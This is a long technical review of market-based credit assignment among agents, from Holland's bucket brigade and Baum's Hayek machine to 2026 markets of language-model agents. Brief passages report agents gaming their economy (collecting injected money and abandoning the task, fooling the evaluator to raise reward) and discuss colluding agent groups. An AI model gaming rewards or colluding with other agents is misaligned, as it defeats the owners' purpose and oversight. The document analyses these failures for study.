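The bucket brigade achieved 29% of the possible improvement over random moves, and profit sharing achieved 51%. Grefenstette warned that the comparison was inconclusive because it depended on settings that nobody yet knew how to tune. But he found similar results on six other problems, and this was one of the harder problems he tested.

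RUDI used profit sharing to choose moves and the bucket brigade to order the rules in each list. Rules in the same chain tend to settle at similar bucket-brigade strengths, so sorting by strength put them next to each other and made them more likely to be inherited together. RUDI needed a lot of computation, since each list had to play 20 games every time RUDI evaluated it, which came to 50,000 games in a run.

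Profit sharing has drawbacks besides the need to mark out and remember whole episodes. Grefenstette points out that the plan assumes a single active chain, so it may not suit systems in which many rules act at once. Profit sharing also gives every rule that acted the same share of the reward, whether the rule was decisive or useless. Repeated episodes can correct this only if the reward is noticeably lower when a useless rule acts.

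### One buyer per link

The new markets have a version of this problem that doesn't go away with time. Gemp and colleagues demonstrated it in the simulated translation market they used to compare auctions. Each agent in that market can translate from one particular language to one other. A task starts in one language and pays $1 when it reaches its target language.

The direct step from French to English costs $0.50, but going through Spanish costs $0.02. The cheapest route from French to Korean runs through Spanish and English and costs $0.04, so a completed task leaves $0.96 to share.

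With only one agent for each step, many points on the route become single-buyer states. Spanish leads only to English, so only one agent can buy a Spanish text. German leads to two languages, but for any given task only one of them is useful, so the other agent has no reason to bid. Each of the three auctions then fails in its own way:

| Auction | What the lone buyer pays | What the seller receives |
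|---|---|---|
| First-price | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| Second-price | Nothing | The buyer's full bid, paid by the platform |
| Credit-conserving | Nothing | Nothing |

In a first-price auction, a buyer with no rivals learns to lower its bid until it pays almost nothing. The agent that translates English into Korean collects $1 and spends 2 cents, so an English text is worth 98 cents to it. But it has no reason to pay even 1 cent, so the agent that translated the text from Spanish can't recover the 1 cent it spent. The chain fails over a cent or two, although the task would make a profit of 96 cents.

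The failure then spreads backwards. Agents that cannot recover their costs go bankrupt, which leaves fewer buyers at the states where they used to buy. If only one buyer remains at a state, the price there also falls to zero. Gemp and colleagues conclude that the whole network must eventually fail because every step costs something.

The credit-conserving auction fails in the same way, because the seller receives only the second-highest bid, and with one bidder that is zero.

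A second-price auction avoids the collapse, but when there is only one buyer, the platform has to cover that buyer's whole bid. At the Spanish point, this required a subsidy of $0.88 per sale, in a market where a finished task earns $1. Every other point on the route with a single buyer needs its own subsidy. If all tasks went from French to Korean, the lone buyers of the Spanish and English texts would bid 97 and 98 cents, and the platform would owe almost $2 in subsidies per task on top of the reward.

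Competition fixed the problem without subsidies. Gemp and colleagues put several agents on each step, with costs that varied by up to 50% in either direction. With two agents per step, markets trained with mirror descent or PPO found the 4-cent route again, and the agents made a profit. The other two bidding methods needed four agents per step.

Two rivals were enough partly because their costs were so similar. Suppose two agents can translate English into Korean, one at a cost of 1.5 cents and the other at 2.5 cents. If an English text is worth 98.5 cents to the first and 97.5 cents to the second, the first has to pay at least 97.5 cents to be sure of winning, so nearly all the value goes to agents earlier in the chain.

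Agents built on language models may differ much more in ability than in cost. If the better agent's rival succeeds only half the time, the text is worth about 48 cents to the rival, and the better agent can win by bidding 49. The earlier agents then share 49 cents instead of 97. Gemp and colleagues did not vary ability in this market, so these figures are calculated from its rules.

### How the loss grows with length

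Even with competition, each agent keeps some of the value as profit. The loss at one link may be small, but it compounds along the chain. The table shows what the first agent would receive for its output if the reward is $1 and every later agent bids a fixed share of what it expects to get. These figures ignore running costs, which would lower them.

| Share that each agent bids | 3 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
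|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90¢ | 38¢ | 0.6¢ |
| 90% | 81¢ | 14¢ | 0.003¢ |
| 80% | 64¢ | 1.4¢ | Practically nothing |

In Holland's system, rules early in a chain were paid late, but in the ideal case they were eventually paid in full. In a first-price market where agents shade their bids, the early agents are paid less for as long as the shading lasts. More competition reduces the loss at each link, but a long chain needs strong competition at every link. Credit shrinks from link to link in a similar way in the trained swarms of Xu and colleagues, because each agent passes back only a fraction of what it receives.

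Bids in Economy of Minds are fixed, so an agent receives the next agent's full bid the first time they work together, with no build-up over repeated passes. The weakness is instead that a newcomer without a rival bids only the small random premium. It pays almost nothing for as long as it remains in the system, and the agent before it earns almost nothing until the newcomer has a competitor. An underpaid agent can last for a while because agents don't pay for their own use of the language model, but rent will eventually remove it. This follows from the rules, but Qi and colleagues did not test it.

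They do prove that the payments can work like a standard method of credit assignment in reinforcement learning, which judges each step by its immediate reward plus the value of the state it leads to. But the proof assumes that the next agent's bid equals, on average, the value of the rest of the task, and this assumption fails in a state with only one buyer.

Another of their theorems shows how small mistakes add up. If every auction picks an agent at most ε worse than the best one available, and there is no discounting, the total loss is at most ε times the number of steps. With a reward of 1 and an ε of 0.02, that limit is 0.06 over three steps and 0.4 over twenty. At 50 steps it equals the entire reward, so the theorem no longer guarantees anything.

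### Short chains so far

Most of the evidence that the new markets work comes from short tasks. News Market tasks averaged 3.12 steps, with a limit of eight, and HotpotQA tasks averaged 2.37, with a limit of six. The route from French to Korean has three steps. ZCS also had no serious trouble with sequences of that length.

The agents also had help with the longer tasks. In News Market, the assessor's instructions already contained part of the right order, so the agents did not have to discover the whole order through prices alone. The experiment shows that a three-step market can cover its costs with such guidance, but it gives little evidence about whether payments alone could organise a chain of thirty steps.

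There are two reasons to expect the new agents to do better than the old rules. A language model can usually do its part of the job from the start, so random variation doesn't have to discover a whole chain before any agent can earn from it. The sequential auctions also don't delete their weakest members on a schedule, which is how Holland's design lost its early rules. But an agent's bidding network still learns what its output is worth from the next agent's current price. A change in the final reward should therefore still work its way back through the chain one link at a time, although nobody has measured how fast.

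Gemp and colleagues varied the number of competitors at each step, but not the number of steps. The limits they list for their design include the need for enough competition and the restriction to one agent acting at a time. A direct test of chain length would copy the Sussex corridor by adding one language at a time to the translation route, with the number of competitors at each step held constant, until the market stops paying the first agent.

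## Why did general rules and their exceptions fail to coexist?

In a default hierarchy, a useful general rule such as "birds fly" is the default, and an exception such as "penguins do not fly" corrects it where it is wrong. A strong overgeneral rule is in effect a default with no working exception, so Holland's hierarchies should have fixed this problem.

Holland wanted default hierarchies partly because they save rules. In a standard test problem, two address digits pick out one of four data digits, and the program has to copy that digit. Without a default, this takes eight rules, one for each address and each possible digit. With a default of "answer 1", it takes five, because only the zeros need their own rules. A program can also learn the default first and add exceptions later without unlearning anything. If one bird in ten is a penguin, the default "birds fly" is right 90% of the time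 even before the program learns the exception.

A general rule and its exception can coexist only if the exception wins whenever both match. Holland relied on specificity to ensure this, by having rules that check more features bid a larger fraction of their strength.

### How protecting the default removes the advantage

Suppose a program sees one bird at a time and has to say whether it can fly. A right answer earns 100 and a wrong one earns nothing. The default rule checks one feature and bids 5% of its strength, while the exception checks two and bids 10%. As shown earlier, once a rule's strength stops changing, its bid equals its income, however specific the rule is. Its strength is therefore its income divided by the fraction it bids.

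| | Average income | Resting strength | Resting bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default, while it also answers for penguins | 90 | 1,800 | 90 |
| Default, once the exception answers for penguins | 100 | 2,000 | 100 |
| Exception | 100 | 1,000 | 100 |

At first the exception can outbid the default by 10 and handle the penguins. The default then handles only birds that fly, so it earns 100 every time and raises its bid to 100, matching the exception's. The exception's lead depended on the default's mistakes, so preventing those mistakes eliminates the lead.

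Under Holland's lottery, the default still wins about 49% of the penguin cases once the two rules settle. The program is then right about 95% of the time, so the exception produces only about half the improvement it should.

If the highest bid always wins, the exception does better for a while. A mistake lowers the default's strength by 5%, and its bid drops from 100 to 95. But after 27 ordinary birds the bid is back to 98.7, and a small disturbance can put the default ahead again. Disturbances are larger in a noisy environment. Smith gives the example of a rule that sells its output for 20 half of the time and otherwise gets nothing. It has a strength of 100 and bids 10, which equals its average income. After one sale it bids 11, and after one failure it bids 9. Bids that move by 10% in a single turn can't reliably keep two rules in order when both bids settle at the same level.

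Taxes make the problem worse because the exception acts less often than the default. Suppose every rule also loses 1% of its strength each cycle. The exception is taxed for ten cycles per reward and ends up bidding about 49. The default earns nine rewards in those ten cycles and bids about 82, so it wins the penguins as well. Its mistakes on them lower its bid to about 77, but that is still enough to outbid the exception, which no longer earns anything.

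The genetic algorithm also favours the default, because a protected default has twice the strength of its exception. The default is therefore more likely to become a parent, and the program is more likely to overwrite the exception. Smith compares their relationship to commensalism, in which one species benefits from another that neither gains nor loses, because the exception earns its 100 whether or not a default exists. He adds that the default might even count as a parasite if its offspring crowd out the exception that protects it. He cites Rick Riolo's 1987 experiments on default hierarchies as evidence that the instability occurs in practice.

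### Remedies that bypass the auction

This account fits Wilson's experiments of 1988, in which bidding failed to encourage default hierarchies. It also suggests why his advice to leave specificity out of payments should help. Suppose both bird rules pay 5% of their strength, but the auction still multiplies each bid by the number of features checked. Both rules settle at a strength of 2,000, so the genetic algorithm does not favor the default. The exception's bid counts as 200 against the default's 100. The exception therefore wins every time the bird is a penguin if the highest bid wins, and about two-thirds of the time if the winner is drawn by a lottery with odds proportional to the bids.

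The weakness of this remedy is that it rewards specificity even when the specific rule is worse. A two-feature rule that is right only 60% of the time settles at a strength of 1,200, and its bid counts as 120. It would override a one-feature rule that is always right. The size of the bonus is a guess about how far the system should trust narrow rules, and a fixed bonus won't suit every problem. Smith and Goldberg (1992), in *Reinforcement learning with classifier systems*, took up the question of how default hierarchies could form adaptively. (This is Robert Smith, not the Smith who wrote the economic analysis of 2008.)

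Holyoak, Koh and Nisbett (1987), in *Conditioning and Learning Within Rule-Based Default Hierarchies*, used a more direct method in a program that simulated how rats learn about danger. They based the program on a framework that Holyoak and Nisbett had developed with Holland. A default rule might be "if there is a tone, expect a shock", with the exception "if there is a tone and a light, expect no shock". Each rule bids a fixed fraction of its strength, with no bonus for specificity. When both rules match, the exception "censors" the default and replaces it for that cycle. The default then loses no strength, so the exception protects it without having to be stronger.

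The program also had a sensible way of finding exceptions. When a previously successful rule made a wrong prediction, the program looked for a new one, favoring unusual features such as a light that had not appeared before. This helped it account for how quickly rats learn that a new signal cancels a familiar warning. In one experiment that Holyoak and colleagues discuss, rats that had learned to fear a noise showed less fear the first time a light came with it. Models that adjust strengths gradually had trouble explaining such fast learning.

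XCS, which selects rules for accuracy, cannot keep a default hierarchy, because a default such as "birds fly" is wrong about penguins and therefore inaccurate. *XCS-DH* (2016) describes a variant that puts two conditions in one rule and judges only the accuracy of the whole, so the default and its exception no longer compete or need separate accounts. In tests on logical functions, the variant relied heavily on these double rules. It learned more slowly than XCS on some problems, probably because it had more possible rules to search, but faster on a hard problem that suited defaults.

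Wilson's change keeps the auction but weights it. Censoring and double rules decide whether a default or its exception takes priority without comparing what the two earn. This seems more reliable, since earnings at equilibrium contain no information about which rule should override the other.

### When the urgent rule has to act first

Baum (1996) and Lettau and Uhlig (1999) independently noticed that an agent's need to be followed by higher bids makes bucket-brigade programs hard to write by hand. A person naturally gives the most urgent rule the highest bid so that it acts first, but then a lower bid is likely to follow.

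Suppose a checking agent bids 9 to inspect a task before a routine agent, which bids 6, completes it. Each time the check runs, the checking agent pays 9 and receives the routine agent's 6. If it starts with 30, it is bankrupt after ten tasks, even if its program is correct and the check is essential.

Many programs that a person could write are therefore unstable. The rule language of classifier systems can express any computation, but Baum and Durdanovic say it is unclear whether stable sets of rules can. They also report that Baum's first economy could solve large block-stacking problems only when it received extra rewards for partial progress. Such rewards can make up an agent's loss when the next bid is less than the agent paid.

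In a default hierarchy, the exception has to bid more than the default but no more than it receives. If the same agent acts after either one and pays it a bid of 10, the exception's bid must fall between the default's bid and 10. Competition among defaults pushes their bids towards 10 and closes the gap. If exceptions have exceptions of their own, several bids must fit in that gap, each higher than the bid of the rule it overrides.

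### Priority by order of entry

Bids in Economy of Minds are fixed rather than based on strength, so a default's bid cannot rise as its exception protects it. A newcomer's bid starts just above that of its highest-bidding eligible rival, so priority initially depends on the order of entry, with no bonus for specificity.

This can work in the exception's favour, because exceptions usually come later. Suppose a default bids 5 and an exception arrives at 5.3. The exception then wins the rare cases. But the program also creates new versions of its richest agent, which is likely to be the default, since it acts most often. A new version will probably make its first bid in an ordinary case, where the exception doesn't bid, so it only has to outbid the old default. It might enter at 5.2, and the next one at 5.4. The version bidding 5.4 also outbids the exception in the rare cases. The exception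 can't raise its bid, so it stops earning and is eventually removed when it can't pay rent.

The program would then need to create the exception again, with a higher bid. Defaults' bids stop rising only when they reach the defaults' average income. Suppose the right action brings in 8 in every case, and the default is wrong in one case out of ten. It then averages 7.2, which leaves a gap of 0.8 for the exception. If the default is wrong in one case out of 200, it averages 7.96 and the gap is only 0.04. This may be smaller than the premium that newcomers add, in which case a newcomer can't place a bid within the gap. If the exception takes over the rare cases, new defaults can afford to bid up to 8, so the gap closes completely.

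The fault of the classifier systems therefore recurs more slowly, as agents are replaced rather than as rules gain strength. This is an inference from the entry and payment rules. Qi and colleagues did not test a default together with its exceptions.

### Exceptions inside a prompt

Language-model agents have a way to avoid this problem that strings of ones, zeros and # symbols lack. An agent's wake-up prompt can include the exception, as in "wake up for birds, but not for penguins". The default agent then doesn't wake up when a penguin appears, so the exception doesn't need to outbid it. This resembles the double rules of XCS-DH, because one account covers both the default and the information about where it fails.

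The finance experiment produced prompts that hold exceptions in this way, though the exceptions are in the instructions for acting. Each agent kept a narrow job, and its prompt gained warnings about how that job goes wrong. The agent that searches company filings began with little more than an instruction to find relevant ones. Its later prompt included instructions to match the exact fiscal period and to distinguish company totals from figures for a single segment. The web-search agent learned not to substitute a figure from the wrong period and to recompute arithmetic from the raw values.

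Qi and colleagues' generalist, which had all four tools, accumulated warnings in its prompt about how to break up a question, which years to report, which totals to prefer, how to keep accounting definitions consistent and how to reconcile sources. It multiplied briefly and then fell back to one copy. If Qi and colleagues are right that a diluted prompt held it back, one agent can usefully hold only so many exceptions, and a system with many of them will need separate agents after all.

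The test provides little evidence about default hierarchies, because the specialists that competed with the generalist divide up routine work. Finding filings and searching the web are parts of ordinary financial research, so these specialists have frequent chances to earn. An agent that guards against a rare case may be just as good at its job as the filing specialist, but it can't earn enough from ordinary questions to survive.

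### What a rare-case agent has to earn

Suppose a guard agent pays rent of 1 per period and is needed once in 200 periods on average. To cover its rent, it must earn at least 200 more than it bids each time it acts, whereas a routine agent that acts every period needs to earn only 1 more than it bids. Qi and colleagues observe that rent keeps bids "slightly below value", but the gap is slight only for agents that act often.

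If a finished task pays 10, as in the earlier example, the guard cannot cover its rent of 1 per period. Even if it could collect the whole 10 without paying anything, it would earn an average of only 0.05 per period.

Yet the guard may be well worth keeping. If a failure in the rare case costs the owner 1,000, preventing it saves an average of 5 per period, five times the rent. The guard's income doesn't reflect that saving when the evaluator pays the same 10 for every successful task. A penalty of 1,000 for failure wouldn't raise that income, because it would fall on whichever agent acted last when the guard was absent, and a successful guard would still receive at most 10. To keep the guard solvent, the evaluator would have to pay more than 200 for handling the rare case well, and competitors would then have a reason to bid that reward away.

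The guard must also survive until its first call. If it starts with 100 in wealth, it has a 61% chance of running out before the rare case comes up. With 200 the chance is 37%, and with about 600 it is 5%. In their proof that the market removes malicious agents, Qi and colleagues note that rent alone will bankrupt an agent that no longer wins. That step depends only on the agent's inactivity, so it also applies to an honest agent whose case takes too long to arrive.

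The loss would hardly show in ordinary tests. An agent needed in one task out of 200 can change average accuracy by at most half a percentage point. With 30 training tasks, as in the finance experiment, such a case has only a 14% chance of appearing, so the market would usually have no opportunity to reward the guard. The tenfold increase in rent on the MATH problems doesn't settle what happens to rarely needed agents. The best run fell from 57.0% to 47.0%, a larger drop than in the mean, but the training set had 20 problems at each of five levels of difficulty and no category that was rare by design.

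The scientific tasks, where verifiers were only sometimes useful, come closest to a measured case. Successful runs at tasks 21 and 36 each used a verifier twice, while the three successful runs reported between those tasks used none. At task 33, verifiers were still in the population of 14 agents, but their wake-up prompts returned a no. So some agents that were not needed on every task stayed in the market, or were at least replaced in time. But the gap was only about 15 tasks, and the verifiers may have earned something during unsuccessful runs in between.

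Abolishing rent would keep the guard in the system, but it would also keep every useless agent that never acts, which is why Holland and Burks taxed inactive rules. The sequential auctions of Gemp and colleagues charge no rent, so a guard could wait indefinitely. It would still have to learn what to bid from the cases in which it competes, and if those cases make up one in 200 tasks, it would get about five of them in a thousand tasks.

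## Did ownership rules and conserved money repair the economy?

In the 1990s Eric Baum of the NEC Research Institute argued that the faults of classifier systems all arose because an agent could make money by harming the system. To prevent this, he required that everything of value have an owner, that agents trade only by choice, and that whatever one agent pays, another receives.

Baum's economies did far better than classifier systems in his own experiments, but when another team rebuilt one of them, it got stuck on small problems. Neither of the main 2026 markets fully meets all three conditions.

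### Trade instead of force

The conditions come from Miller and Drexler, who compared markets with natural ecosystems. An animal can take its food by force, so predators and prey put more and more resources into teeth and armour. Trees use energy to grow tall trunks and outgrow their neighbours, when moss could catch the same light. If nobody can take things by force, an agent that wants something has to offer the owner something in return.

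Miller and Drexler therefore describe an idealised market in which nobody can take a resource from its owner, trade never increases the amount of anything, and only a mint can make money. A program can make theft impossible, whereas human law can only punish it. In a companion paper, *Markets and Computation* (Miller and Drexler, 1988), they point out that object-oriented languages already gave programmers a form of property rights by stopping one part of a program from changing another part's data. They wanted to extend this protection to processor time and memory, so that each piece of software would pay for what it used.

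They proposed conserved money to fix a problem in programs like Eurisko, where a heuristic could raise its own score. They expected that banning self-reward would only lead heuristics to reward each other and pay kickbacks to the judges that favoured them. If money is conserved, two agents that pass 10 units back and forth still have only 10 between them. If they also have to pay for computing, they go broke unless someone outside the pair pays them.

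Miller and Drexler listed fraud, monopoly, booms and slumps, and public goods as problems that would remain even with these rules.

Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2001), in *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds*, trace conserved credit slightly further back, to systems that Schmidhuber designed in 1987, though agents in those systems could still steal from one another. They object that Holland's economy could create money from nothing. Payments between rules did not create money, but under the first patent every active rule received the full reward, so each extra active rule brought in more money.

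### Why harm should not pay

Suppose a research agent sells its notes to a writing agent, whose answer earns 10 from outside the economy. If we ignore running costs, the notes are worth 10 to the writing agent, and it bids the full amount. A new editing agent then has to bid more than 10 to work on the notes first.

If the editor's changes raise the reward to 12, the writer will pay up to 12 for the edited notes, and the editor can make almost 2, the value it added. If the changes lower the reward to 8, the writer will pay no more than 8, and the editor loses at least 2.

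The same reasoning applies to longer chains. Payments between agents cancel when we add up all their accounts. If no agent accepts a losing trade, a newcomer's profit can't come out of another agent's account. Baum and Durdanovic conclude that a new agent can make money only by increasing what the whole system earns from the world.

This conclusion depends on agents refusing trades that lose money. The first agents in Baum's economies were random programs, which accept bad trades. He relied on bankruptcy to remove them, but until they go bankrupt, other agents can profit from their mistakes, as in a bubble.

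Bids also have to be close to full value. Suppose the writer has been buying the notes for 6 and making a profit of 4. The editor could buy them for 7, damage them so that the answer earns only 8 instead of 10, and refuse to sell them for less than 7.50. The writer still gains 0.50 by paying. Every trade is profitable, yet the system now earns 2 less, and the editor's profit comes from the margin the writer used to keep. The writer can prevent this by bidding just over 8 for the undamaged notes, but only if it can revise its bid in time. Otherwise, the system needs competing writers who push the bid up.

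Finally, the outside reward is the measure of value in this argument, so an agent that raises the reward by fooling the evaluator counts as productive.

### One owner for the whole world

Baum called his economy the Hayek machine, after the economist Friedrich Hayek. It auctions the entire world, such as all the blocks in a stacking puzzle, to one agent at a time.

Each agent simulates its own moves and bids its estimate of the resulting state's value, up to its total wealth. The highest bidder pays the previous owner, as in the bucket brigade. It then makes its moves and collects any reward that arrives before the next auction.

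The owner can bid in that next auction. If it estimates that it can bring the puzzle to a state worth 9 and the best rival bids 7, it can bid 9, win, and pay itself, so refusing to sell costs it nothing.

New agents get their money from existing ones. An agent with more than ten times the standard starting wealth creates a mutated copy of itself and pays the copy's starting wealth from its own account. In return, it usually gets a tenth of the copy's profits plus a small fixed sum. The starting wealth equals the largest reward on offer, so the copy can afford any sensible bid.

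The program removes an agent as soon as its wealth falls below the amount it started with and returns the rest to the parent, so a bad child has little time to do damage. A child that starts with 200 and loses 3 on its first puzzle disappears, and the parent gets back 197. But the rule can also remove good agents that are unlucky. The good agent from the earlier example, which pays 5 for an 80% chance of 10, would have a one in four chance of removal.

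Agents also pay a tiny tax on every instruction they run, which discourages wasteful programs.

### How well it worked

The main test was Blocks World. The program is given a stack of coloured blocks and has to copy it, using blocks of the same colours scattered over three other stacks. It can move only the top block of a stack, and it must signal when it has finished. It earns one unit per block for a correct copy and nothing otherwise.

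Baum and Durdanovic compared their economy with a neural network that learned to evaluate positions and with genetic programming, which breeds complete programs. Some runs had a hand-made feature that counted how many blocks were already correct.

| Method | Counting feature supplied | Stack height solved |
|---|---|---|
| Hayek machine, best run | Yes | 200 (almost 90% of puzzles) |
| Hayek machine | No | About 50 |
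| Neural network | Yes | 8 |
| Neural network | No | 4 |
| Genetic programming | Tried in some runs | 4 (80% of puzzles) |

The rivals had an easier version of the task, in which the program did not have to recognise that it had finished. The gap is still very large. The feature does not explain it, because the economy beat the network even when only the network had the feature. The economy discovered the exact counting rule for itself when given an addition to its language that made useful changes easier to find. But its version ran perhaps 100 times slower than the built-in one, so after a week it reliably solved only 20 blocks.

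The comparison covers methods that learn from reward. Planning programs that knew the goal in advance could also solve large puzzles, and one solved a simpler 100-block problem in 11 minutes.

Part of the economy's strength came from searching before each purchase. About a thousand agents tried different sequences of moves on copies of the puzzle, and the highest bid usually came from the agent that had made the most progress. In the 2026 markets, agents bid before they produce any text, so the auction can't compare finished attempts.

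The economy also learned to unscramble about half of each Rubik's cube. In one set of runs, it was rewarded for each correctly placed piece, counted in a fixed order up to the first mistake. It placed about 10 of the 20 movable pieces and then stopped improving.

On Rush Hour, the sliding-car puzzle, it solved 15 of the 40 commercial puzzles, but this total combines several runs. The best single run could solve nine, and a typical run about five. Genetic programming solved none of the original puzzles, only easier versions with some cars removed.

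### Breaking the conditions on purpose

Baum and Durdanovic also ran versions that broke their own rules. In one, they chose the winner of each auction by a lottery weighted by the bids, as in ZCS. These runs never solved puzzles with more than six blocks, even with the counting feature, and made no progress on Rubik's cube.

They attribute the failure to weaker property rights, since an owner can no longer keep the world by outbidding everyone else. But a lottery also makes the system choose worse moves. If 999 agents bid 50 and the only agent with the right move bids 51, that agent wins about one auction in a thousand. The experiment shows that this economy needed the highest bid to win, but not how much of the damage came from the loss of ownership.

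In other runs, money entered from outside, either because the researchers gave it to new agents or because of bugs. The agents quickly learned to collect this money and stopped cooperating on the puzzles. This is the most direct evidence for conserving money, although Baum and Durdanovic give no scores for these runs.

Taxes on computation could also remove money from the economy too fast. Taxes between a ten-millionth and a hundred-thousandth of a unit per instruction made no clear difference, but a higher tax left the economy with nearly random agents. Every agent computes a bid in every auction, so small charges add up. Suppose 1,000 agents each run 50 instructions in each of 20 auctions. A tax of a millionth of a unit per instruction removes 1 unit in total, while a tax of a ten-thousandth removes 100, twice the reward for a 50-block puzzle.

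The runs took a day or more and varied a lot by chance, so Baum and Durdanovic claim only that the differences were obvious. That claim is fair for the lottery, where the limit fell from 200 blocks to six, but the effects of smaller violations are harder to judge.

### Good rules, but which language?

The same economic principles gave very different results depending on the agents' programming language. Baum's first version needed rewards for partial progress. The second used a language similar to machine code and was ineffective. The third produced the results above. The fourth, Hayek4, gave each agent rules for rewriting text and found a set of agents that could solve stacks of any height.

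None of these economies solved Rubik's cube. Ownership rules and conserved money can stop bad agents from profiting, but they can't create good ones, and after a certain point the next useful step needed a longer piece of code than random variation could find.

Baum and Durdanovic tried to improve the supply of new agents by letting some agents write others and share in the profits of the agents they wrote. Miller and Drexler had proposed similar royalties for heuristics that create other heuristics. After a week, this version did 30% to 50% better than a control that replaced the agents' creations with random mutations. But the extra computing took so much time that this version did no better than the simpler system.

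### Another team tries it

Kwee and colleagues rebuilt Hayek4 and found it hard to reproduce. They wrote that "making Hayek stable still seems to remain an art".

They first gave their system the five rules that Baum and Durdanovic had reported as a universal solver. It reached stacks of 20 blocks within 800 puzzles and 30 blocks within 1,000, so the payments did not prevent a good set of agents from working.

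Then they let agents have children, still without mutation. Progress became much slower, probably because each new child entered with a bid just above the highest existing one and so always won its first auction. Economy of Minds uses nearly the same entry rule, so its new agents could disrupt a working population in the same way.

When the system had to find its own agents, it typically reached stacks of about five blocks and then stopped improving. Kwee and colleagues had changed parts of Baum's setup, including fixing the reward at 100 regardless of puzzle size and limiting each agent to one rule, so their result doesn't refute his. It does show that the three conditions were not enough to make the economy reliable.

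They had more success with a small maze adapted from one that Cliff and Ross had used to test memory. With one bit of memory, the economy learned to solve it after about 1,000 attempts. The population grew to 1,000 or more and then shrank to eight agents, one more than necessary. All their bids settled at 100, the size of the reward, so each agent paid as much as it received. Grefenstette had described this equilibrium for the bucket brigade. The economy reached it in a chain of at most six agents.

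Few others followed up on this work. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) lists only two direct extensions of the Hayek machine, one that added memory and the second-price auctions of Chang and colleagues in 2020. The case for Baum's conditions therefore rests mostly on his own group's experiments.

### Do the 2026 markets meet the conditions?

Economy of Minds keeps the Hayek machine's central rule that one agent acts at a time, but an owner can't always refuse to sell. Suppose an agent that carries out derivations has paid 5 for a physics problem and solved the first part, and the best offer from another role is 2. Normally the agent's own fixed bid of 5 would win again, so the agent would pay itself and continue. But in the scientific tasks, the same role can't act twice in a row, so the agent has to sell for 2 and loses 3.

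This restriction may have had practical reasons. Cloudcast, the programming task, had no such ban, and in one attempt the submitting role took the last six turns in a row. But Cloudcast restricted owners in another way by letting only submitting agents bid near the end.

Some things in Cloudcast also have no owner. Each attempt starts from the last program that passed verification, but the first agent in the attempt pays the house for that program, not the agent that wrote it. An agent therefore earns nothing if its change helps only in a later attempt, and pays nothing for hidden damage it leaves behind. Agents also don't pay for model calls, whereas the Hayek machine charged its agents for computing.

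Adding new money is a bigger departure from Baum's rules. Qi and colleagues give every newcomer starting wealth, and their published procedure does not take it from the parent. If that wealth equals the reward for one task and one newcomer arrives per task, newcomers bring in at least half of the money entering the economy. The entry rule makes newcomers outbid everyone in their first auction, so the agents that sell to them collect some of this money whether or not the newcomers are useful.

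This also weakens a result about collusion. Qi and colleagues prove that a group of colluding agents dies out if the group, and every subgroup that might survive, loses money in its dealings with outsiders. Payments inside the group cancel out, as Miller and Drexler had argued. But a group that breaks even can survive, and what it earns from newcomers counts as outside income. Starting wealth could therefore keep a useless group alive. This follows from the rules, but the experiments did not test it.

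The replay after a bankruptcy fixes a different problem. Economy of Minds doesn't limit bids to an agent's wealth, so an agent with 1 left can still pay 8, and the seller receives 7 that the buyer never had. If the buyer ends the task bankrupt, the replay resets the seller's account, which takes back the 8.

The sequential auctions of Gemp and colleagues come closer to meeting Baum's conditions. Their agents pay for their own model use, learn what to bid, and can avoid a bad purchase by bidding almost nothing. In the retrieval tasks, the bidding networks receive an ownership marker, which suggests that an owner can bid to keep its text. In the stricter mathematics task, agents that write solutions bid first, then agents that check them, then agents that revise them, so an agent that has just acted cannot bid in the next auction.

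Even full ownership would not help an agent selling a state that has only one buyer. An agent that translates French into Spanish can refuse to give the Spanish text away, but it gains nothing by keeping the text because it can't translate it into English itself. Miller and Drexler listed monopoly as an unsolved problem, and monopoly made the translation market fail even though the market's payments conserved money.

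The table compares the published rules of the two systems with those of the Hayek machine. It does not include tests of how much each difference matters.

| Condition | Hayek machine | Economy of Minds | Sequential auctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything has an owner | Yes. One agent owns the world, and agents pay for computing | Partly. One agent owns the current task, but model calls are free and nobody owns the program between Cloudcast attempts | Mostly. One agent owns the text and pays for its model use, but the assessor's scores are free |
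| The owner can refuse to sell | Yes, by outbidding the others and paying itself | Only if its fixed bid is highest. Not in the scientific tasks, where a role cannot act twice running, or near the end of Cloudcast, where only submitting agents can bid | Apparently yes in the retrieval tasks. Not in the mathematics task, where the order of roles decides who can bid |
| Buyers decide what to pay | Yes, by their own formula and up to their wealth | No. The program sets each bid once, just above the highest rival | Yes, through a trained network |
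| Payments between agents conserve money | Yes | Yes, and a replay cancels payments after a bankruptcy | Yes with first-price auctions. Second-price auctions need subsidies |
| New agents bring no outside money | Yes, once the first reward has arrived. Parents pay for their children | No. Each newcomer receives starting wealth | Yes, in that no new agents arrive during training |

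## What can language-model bidders do that simple rules could not?

The agents in Baum's economies exploited flaws in the accounts, but they found each flaw only through random variation. Classifier rules had no representation of the market they were in. A language-model agent can read the rules of its market and work out in advance what they reward. It can also predict how rivals will bid and what the evaluator will accept, exchange messages with those rivals, and act for an owner outside the system.

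The main markets of 2026 give little evidence about how these abilities affect the old faults. The program fixes every bid in Economy of Minds, and the small networks in the sequential auctions base their bids only on the current turn's profit. Gemp and colleagues leave malicious bidding and collusion to future work. In their trained swarms, Xu and colleagues let a language model choose its bid, but they train it to raise the whole group's reward, so they don't test a self-interested bidder.

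The best evidence comes from other simulations, in which language models set prices or act for competing users. None of these has a bucket brigade, so applying their results to a chain of bidders is an inference.

### Looking beyond the next sale

Foresight should help language-model bidders with long chains of actions. The bucket brigade learned such chains slowly because the effect of a reward moved back only one link at a time. A language model that understands the task can estimate what its work is worth before anyone has bought it. The estimate may be rough, since the models in *MarketBench* were poor judges of their own costs and chances of success.

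Foresight could also prevent the collapse at single-buyer states. In the translation market, the lone English-to-Korean agent paid almost nothing, and its suppliers went bankrupt. A buyer that expected to trade again would pay a little over 2 cents. That would cover both earlier translators' costs if the second passed on the first one's share, and the buyer would keep about 96 cents on every later task. Nobody has tested whether language models would do this.

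### When language models set prices

Karten, Crow and Jin (2026), in *Agent Bazaar*, had five firms sell the same product for 365 simulated days. A language model ran each firm and chose its price and how much stock to buy each day. The product cost the firm 1 per unit, and each firm started with 500 in cash and had daily overheads of 2. Customers looked at a random sample of firms and bought from the cheapest. These are the results when each customer saw three prices:

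| Model running the firms | Firms that went bankrupt | Price as a multiple of unit cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 3.42 |
| GPT 5.4 | 67% | 3.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 1.94 |

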